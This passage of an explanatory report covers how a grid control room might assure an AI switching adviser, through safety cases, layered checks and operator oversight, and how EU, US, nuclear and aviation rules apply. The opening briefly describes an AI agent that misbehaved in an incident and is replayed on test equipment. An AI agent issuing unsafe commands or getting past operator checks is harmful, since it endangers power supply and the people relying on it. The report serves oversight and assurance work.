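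Before a restart, the organisation should rebuild the agent from a verified copy and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Records matter because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains, an AI may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what it did. Replaying the agent's recorded commands on test equipment shows whether the server now refuses them. Running the agent again in the same situation is a much weaker test, because an agent that misbehaves in one run out of 20 will pass a single repeat 95% of the time. It would take 59 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 20.

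## The assurance case and what regulators require

Once the control room has test results, monitors, limits, drills and a fallback plan for the switching adviser, someone must decide whether these are enough to put the adviser into use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the argument is only about harm, engineers usually call it a safety case.

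Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Each owner had to explain to a regulator why its own platform was safe, instead of only following general rules.

### What the case adds to the test report

A supplier may offer other documents instead of an assurance case. A test report records what testers did and found, such as 299 live overloads without a dangerous proposal. A certificate states that a product meets a named standard, but usually doesn't cover the control room where the buyer will use it. A compliance checklist shows that staff completed each required task. The adviser could have all three and still be unsuitable for this control room, for example if the tests ended in February and most overloads come in July.

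An assurance case connects claims to evidence through an argument. "The adviser makes a dangerous proposal in fewer than 1 in 100 overloads" is a claim, and the 299 results are evidence for it. The argument consists of the reasons the results support the claim: the overloads were separate problems, they resembled those the adviser will face, and the model has not changed since. Owners and regulators can easily agree on the results but disagree about the argument.

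Counter-evidence is anything that weakens a claim, such as the missing summer afternoons or a bad proposal that engineers explained away. A good case presents it beside the claim and either shows why the claim still holds or makes a more modest one.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed. The top claim is at the root, with sub-claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. This makes it easy to spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but the reasoning can still be bad even when the diagram is neat.

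### Two methods from York

The York researchers also publish methods for building such cases. AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, 2021) covers a single learned model in six stages:

1. Describe what the model does in the larger system and which dangers it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements that testers can check on the model.
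3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the type of model and the way engineers trained it.
5. Test the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once installed, and that the system copes with its errors.

Each stage produces evidence and a part of the argument. For the switching adviser, the second stage is probably the hardest. The rule "Never propose an action that puts a line above its 15-minute rating" is easy to test, but what the operators care about is "Don't leave town C on one line without good reason", which no one can test until someone defines a good reason.

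AMLAS is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. A 2025 extension, AMLAS-RL, adapts it to reinforcement learning. A forecasting model that is retrained every day, like ERCOT's, would need a new assurance case each day unless the argument covered the retraining procedure.

SACE (*Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments*, 2022) covers the whole system and its surroundings but, like AMLAS, sets no pass mark. It adds stages on the operating context, dangerous scenarios, failures of other components, and what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. A SACE case should reveal, for example, that a model that meets every requirement in its AMLAS case can still be dangerous because a neighbouring control room is switching the same lines.

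### A short case for the switching adviser

The top claim might be: "Version 1 of the adviser may advise operators in this control room to open or close B–C, inside its operating domain. Its advice will lead to a dangerous action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 overloads, and the operators can manage without it." At 50 overloads a year, that is less than one dangerous action in 200 years. The figures and results here are invented.

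| Sub-claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence | Approval lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know when conditions leave the operating domain | Monitors detected every false and missing reading in tests | No sensor measures what the neighbours are doing | A monitor fails, or a neighbour installs a similar adviser |
| The adviser makes a dangerous proposal in fewer than 1 in 100 overloads | 299 live overloads in shadow mode and 2,995 simulated ones | The live run included few hot days | It makes one dangerous live proposal, or engineers retrain it |
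| The power-flow check misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous proposals | It blocked 299 that engineers inserted | The engineers may have chosen obvious ones | It misses one, or the grid changes |
| Operators stop at least nine in ten of those the check misses | 29 operators each stopped one in a simulator | They knew they were in a test | An operator accepts one in a drill |
| Operators can relieve A–C without the adviser | The slowest crew took 14 minutes | The line allows only 15 | A drill takes longer than 15 minutes |

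If the adviser, the check and the operators fail independently, a dangerous action gets through in 1 of every 100,000 overloads, a tenth of the target rate. Each of the three figures has a confidence level of 95%, so the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. The adviser, the power-flow check and the operator's screen all take breaker positions from SCADA. If a false position leads to a dangerous proposal in 1 of 2,000 overloads, and neither the check nor the operator can detect the error, the rate of undetected dangerous proposals is at least five times the target, and no improvement to the model would fix this.

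The operator could instead telephone the substation to confirm the breaker positions before switching. If that call catches nine in ten false readings, the total falls to about 1 in 17,000 and meets the target. The call is then part of the safety argument, so a manager who drops it to save five minutes cancels the approval. The manager would learn this from the written case.

If the company later wants the adviser to open B–C by itself, the assurance case can no longer rely on the sub-claim that operators reject bad proposals. To keep the same total, the power-flow check must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous proposals, and showing this takes 2,995 inserted proposals. An automatic step must also replace the telephone call.

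### Do such cases mislead the people who write them?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

Critics of safety cases often cite the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A control room could likewise assume that an AI adviser is safe because it has made good proposals for years.

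The bias exists without a safety case too. An assumption can be easier to miss in a checklist, because nobody has to write down the reasoning. But this doesn't fully answer Leveson's objection, since a long, orderly document can also make reviewers less suspicious.

A better reply is to change how people write the case. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the reasons why each claim might be false and gaining confidence only by eliminating them. A case that lists no doubts is then unfinished. The owner can also pay a separate team with its own access to the data to attack the case, and give the decision to someone who is free to refuse approval. People who didn't build the adviser should fill in the counter-evidence column.

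There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases, or these changes to them, make systems safer. The main argument for using a safety case is that the control room will make the decision anyway, and putting the reasoning in writing lets outsiders challenge it.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk under EU law

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only binding law among the rules compared here that legislators wrote specifically for AI. It puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft official guidelines, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

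- Its supplier intends it as a safety component.
- It helps to run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heat or water.
- Its user is a "critical entity", a company that the state has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience.

AI in aircraft and trains can be high-risk by another route, through the laws on those products.

The third condition means that an adviser could be high-risk at a designated grid company and exempt at a neighboring undesignated one, even if it could do the same damage at both. A designated company doesn't have to tell its supplier about its status. It can require compliance in the purchase contract instead.

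In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. Tools used only for the non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or assistance to users don't qualify, but an AI whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies even if it is used only for those purposes.

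The Commission had published examples in May, before this change:

| Use of AI | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | High-risk |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | High-risk |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical grid functions, such as load distribution or shutdown | High-risk |
| Forecasting electricity demand, with safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk |
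| Planning maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | Not high-risk |
| Warning a grid control centre of likely outages | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting grid imbalances every 15 minutes | Not high-risk |

The European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It also lists a grid anomaly detector as not high-risk because an operator checks its findings, but a detector that supports decisions on load distribution normally has an operator too. The Commission accepts that an error in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but excludes the forecast because the link to harm is not direct. Yet such an error can leave a grid short of reserves without anyone having approved the shortfall.

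The outage warning is the example closest to the switching adviser. The Commission excludes it because it doesn't act by itself, it is one precaution among several, and a false warning doesn't cause an outage. The last reason doesn't apply to the adviser, because both towns could lose power if it recommends opening A–B and the operator agrees. A blackout that reaches a hospital endangers health, so the July amendment probably makes the adviser a safety component, whatever its supplier calls it. The argument is stronger if the adviser can open B–C by itself.

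Nobody can yet be certain whether the adviser is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version of the guidelines is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. A designated grid company would be prudent to treat the adviser as high-risk in the meantime.

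### What the Act requires, and when

The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life and test it against thresholds chosen beforehand. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The supplier must also declare the system's accuracy and make the system robust against errors and attacks, for instance with a backup. The Act also requires technical documentation and automatic logs. The user must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it.

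The Act doesn't specify how accurate or robust a system has to be, or require an outside inspection of the adviser before use. Of the uses the Act lists directly, the July amendment provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Suppliers of non-biometric infrastructure AI assess their own systems, so the EU conformity mark on an adviser would be its supplier's own declaration, and the control room would still need its own assurance case.

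Suppliers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives a general deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 days if the AI may have caused a death and two days for infrastructure disruption.

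Suppose an operator follows the adviser's recommendation to open B–C, lightning strikes A–C, and town C loses power for two hours. The consultancy RSM explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough, so the operator's decision doesn't remove the duty to report. But it is unclear whether a two-hour power cut is "irreversible", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many such terms undefined or vague. If a patient died because of the power cut, the incident would count as serious whether or not the disruption was irreversible.

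Infrastructure companies already report incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Latham & Watkins describe a proposal to let sectors with equivalent reporting rules keep using them, and report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This would avoid duplicate reports, but the sector's authority would need to ask what part the AI played in each failure.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to infrastructure AI and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product laws. The reporting duty concerns high-risk systems, so it is in effect postponed too. A weaker duty already applies to all AI. Suppliers and users must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular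 level.

Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. An adviser that entered service in November 2027 could run for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, and its supplier could keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

If retraining counts as a significant change, the exemption discourages owners from correcting a drifting model, because retraining would bring it under the full requirements and leaving it alone would not. The amended article doesn't settle whether retraining counts.

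### American grid rules and voluntary guidance

American grid companies must follow NERC's reliability standards. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, after the 2003 blackout, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards apply to what a company does, whether or not it uses AI to do it.

Several standards affect the switching adviser. Certified operators have to staff the control room, so an AI can't replace them. The company must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. It must also have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. An AI that filters alarms should have the same kind of monitor, even if it's legally debatable whether the filter is part of the processor. Other standards control access to important computers and changes to them.

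An adviser that opens line B–C on its own resembles a remedial action scheme, the automatic switching that grid companies already use. NERC requires an outside review before such a scheme enters service and another evaluation at least every five years. But NERC's definition covers only conditions set in advance, and the adviser is meant for all other conditions. It could therefore avoid a review that much simpler equipment has to pass. NERC could prevent this by applying the review to any software that switches transmission lines on its own.

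CISA and its partners state that their nine-agency guidance of December 2025 is voluntary and overrides no existing law. They say owners face difficulty proving compliance because current AI standards are mostly for office systems, AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants, and auditors may be unable to trace its decisions. The agencies want logs that identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell who or what sent a command. They leave open whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for this setting.

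NIST plans to add a profile for critical infrastructure to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The two-page *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 7 April 2026) outlines the profile's scope. The profile is meant to help owners choose risk-management practices and tell suppliers what they require. It will cover old equipment, testing, attacks, deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

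The note contains no requirements. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed no later step on the profile, and NIST was revising the framework itself.

Two other NIST drafts are easy to confuse with the profile. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the first, which covers cybersecurity and whose examples include AI that balances loads on a power grid. The second is the September draft of NIST's general guide to OT security. The announcement of its main changes doesn't mention AI. The October practices on AI agent incidents are voluntary too.

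### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear regulators can already refuse a change that affects safety, whether or not it involves AI. In Britain, a nuclear site's licence requires its holder to produce and assess safety cases. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which is advice and doesn't change any licence.

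The three regulators say an AI needs more care when it has more autonomy or when its failure would have worse consequences. They start from established nuclear engineering, which uses separate and different safeguards to limit the harm from any one failure, and add advice on human factors, system design and managing a model over its life. In October 2024 the American regulator also published a study in which the Southwest Research Institute looked for gaps in the regulator's existing rules.

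European air traffic law comes closest to requiring an assurance case for a control-room AI. Before changing the systems that controllers rely on, a provider of air traffic services must give a "complete, documented and valid argument" that the change will meet its safety criteria and keep meeting them. This rule is already binding, and it applies whether or not the new software uses AI.

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to AI covered by aviation law, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's detailed AI guidance, including the June draft, is meant to show companies how to meet such rules and is not yet binding.

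The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is also a plan, not a regulation. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use, and proposes starting with low-risk applications. Suppliers that follow the roadmap or EASA's guidance would still need the ordinary approval for aviation systems.

### Where the authorities agree and conflict

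| Rules or advice | Status | What brings an AI under them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Its purpose, the effect of its failure and the owner's designation |
| NERC standards | Binding | The work the grid company does |
| European air traffic rules | Binding | A change to the systems behind the service |
| Nuclear licences | Binding | A change that affects safety |
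| Joint nuclear paper, EASA and FAA guidance on AI | Advice | Use in that industry, with more care for more autonomy or harm |
| Nine-agency guidance, NIST's planned profile | Voluntary | Use in critical infrastructure |

The authorities broadly agree that owners should demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm, keep people in charge, monitor the AI in use and plan for its failure.

Government rules and guidance differ on model updates. CISA advises owners to keep refining models with new data, while EASA's 2024 guidance accepts only models that stay frozen after approval. The AI Act exempts older systems unless they are significantly changed, which gives their owners a reason to avoid major updates. A company that supplies the same forecasting model to a power grid and an airport may need two update policies.

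The AI Act and EASA also differ on what makes an AI risky. The Act gives weight to the supplier's intended purpose, while EASA asks whether people independently verify the output. The supplier could describe the adviser as an efficiency tool, but EASA would look at whether people independently verify its advice, which would reveal the problem with a 30-second prompt.

None of these documents gives a numerical reliability target for AI advice. They don't specify how often an AI adviser may propose something dangerous, how many overloads it must handle in shadow mode, how long an operator needs to check a proposal, or how much drift is too much. Other infrastructure rules contain many numerical requirements, from safety integrity levels (SILs) for a pump trip to how many minutes a line may carry an overload.

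Regulators have good reasons not to set a numerical target. One figure could not suit both a demand forecast and a tool that advises on switching, and a strict figure would be meaningless if no test could confirm it. But an owner that chooses its own target can choose one its product already meets. Regulators could require the owner to state a target before testing, defend it in the assurance case, and report how often the AI misses it. After a few years, regulators would have the data to set limits for particular uses.

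### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the adviser recommends opening A–B, the operator accepts within the 30 seconds allowed, and both towns lose power. CISA says humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but three groups of humans are involved.

The owner answers to the regulator. NERC penalises the grid company, even if a supplier wrote the software, and a nuclear licence holder can't pass its duties to a contractor. This is reasonable because the owner chose how much authority to give the AI adviser, how many operators to employ and what fallback to keep.

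**The supplier** has most of the duties for a high-risk system under the AI Act, including risk management and technical documentation. Its liability to the owner depends mostly on their contract. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product from December 2026. It lets people claim for death, injury or damaged property without proving negligence, but a grid company can't use it to recover its own losses.

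An owner that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another AI system into one, also legally becomes the supplier and takes over the supplier's duties. The July amendment requires the original supplier to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for tests. The original supplier has no such duty if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An owner building a control-room adviser on a general-purpose product should check for this exclusion before signing. Companies whose models or tools go into a high-risk system must separately agree in writing what information and access they will provide, with an exception for some free and open-source tools.

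The operator is responsible for using the available tools and time with reasonable care. Operators may face discipline, or prosecution in extreme cases. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Operators deserve blame if they skipped a ten-minute check without good reason, but not if they had only 30 seconds and no independent information, even if the log shows that they pressed "accept".

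CISA wants owners to define everyone's responsibilities before an incident, partly to avoid confusion over liability. For the adviser, the owner should record who set the 30-second limit, who accepted the test results and who can withdraw approval. The person who signs the assurance case should have the power to lengthen that limit and the budget to hire another operator.
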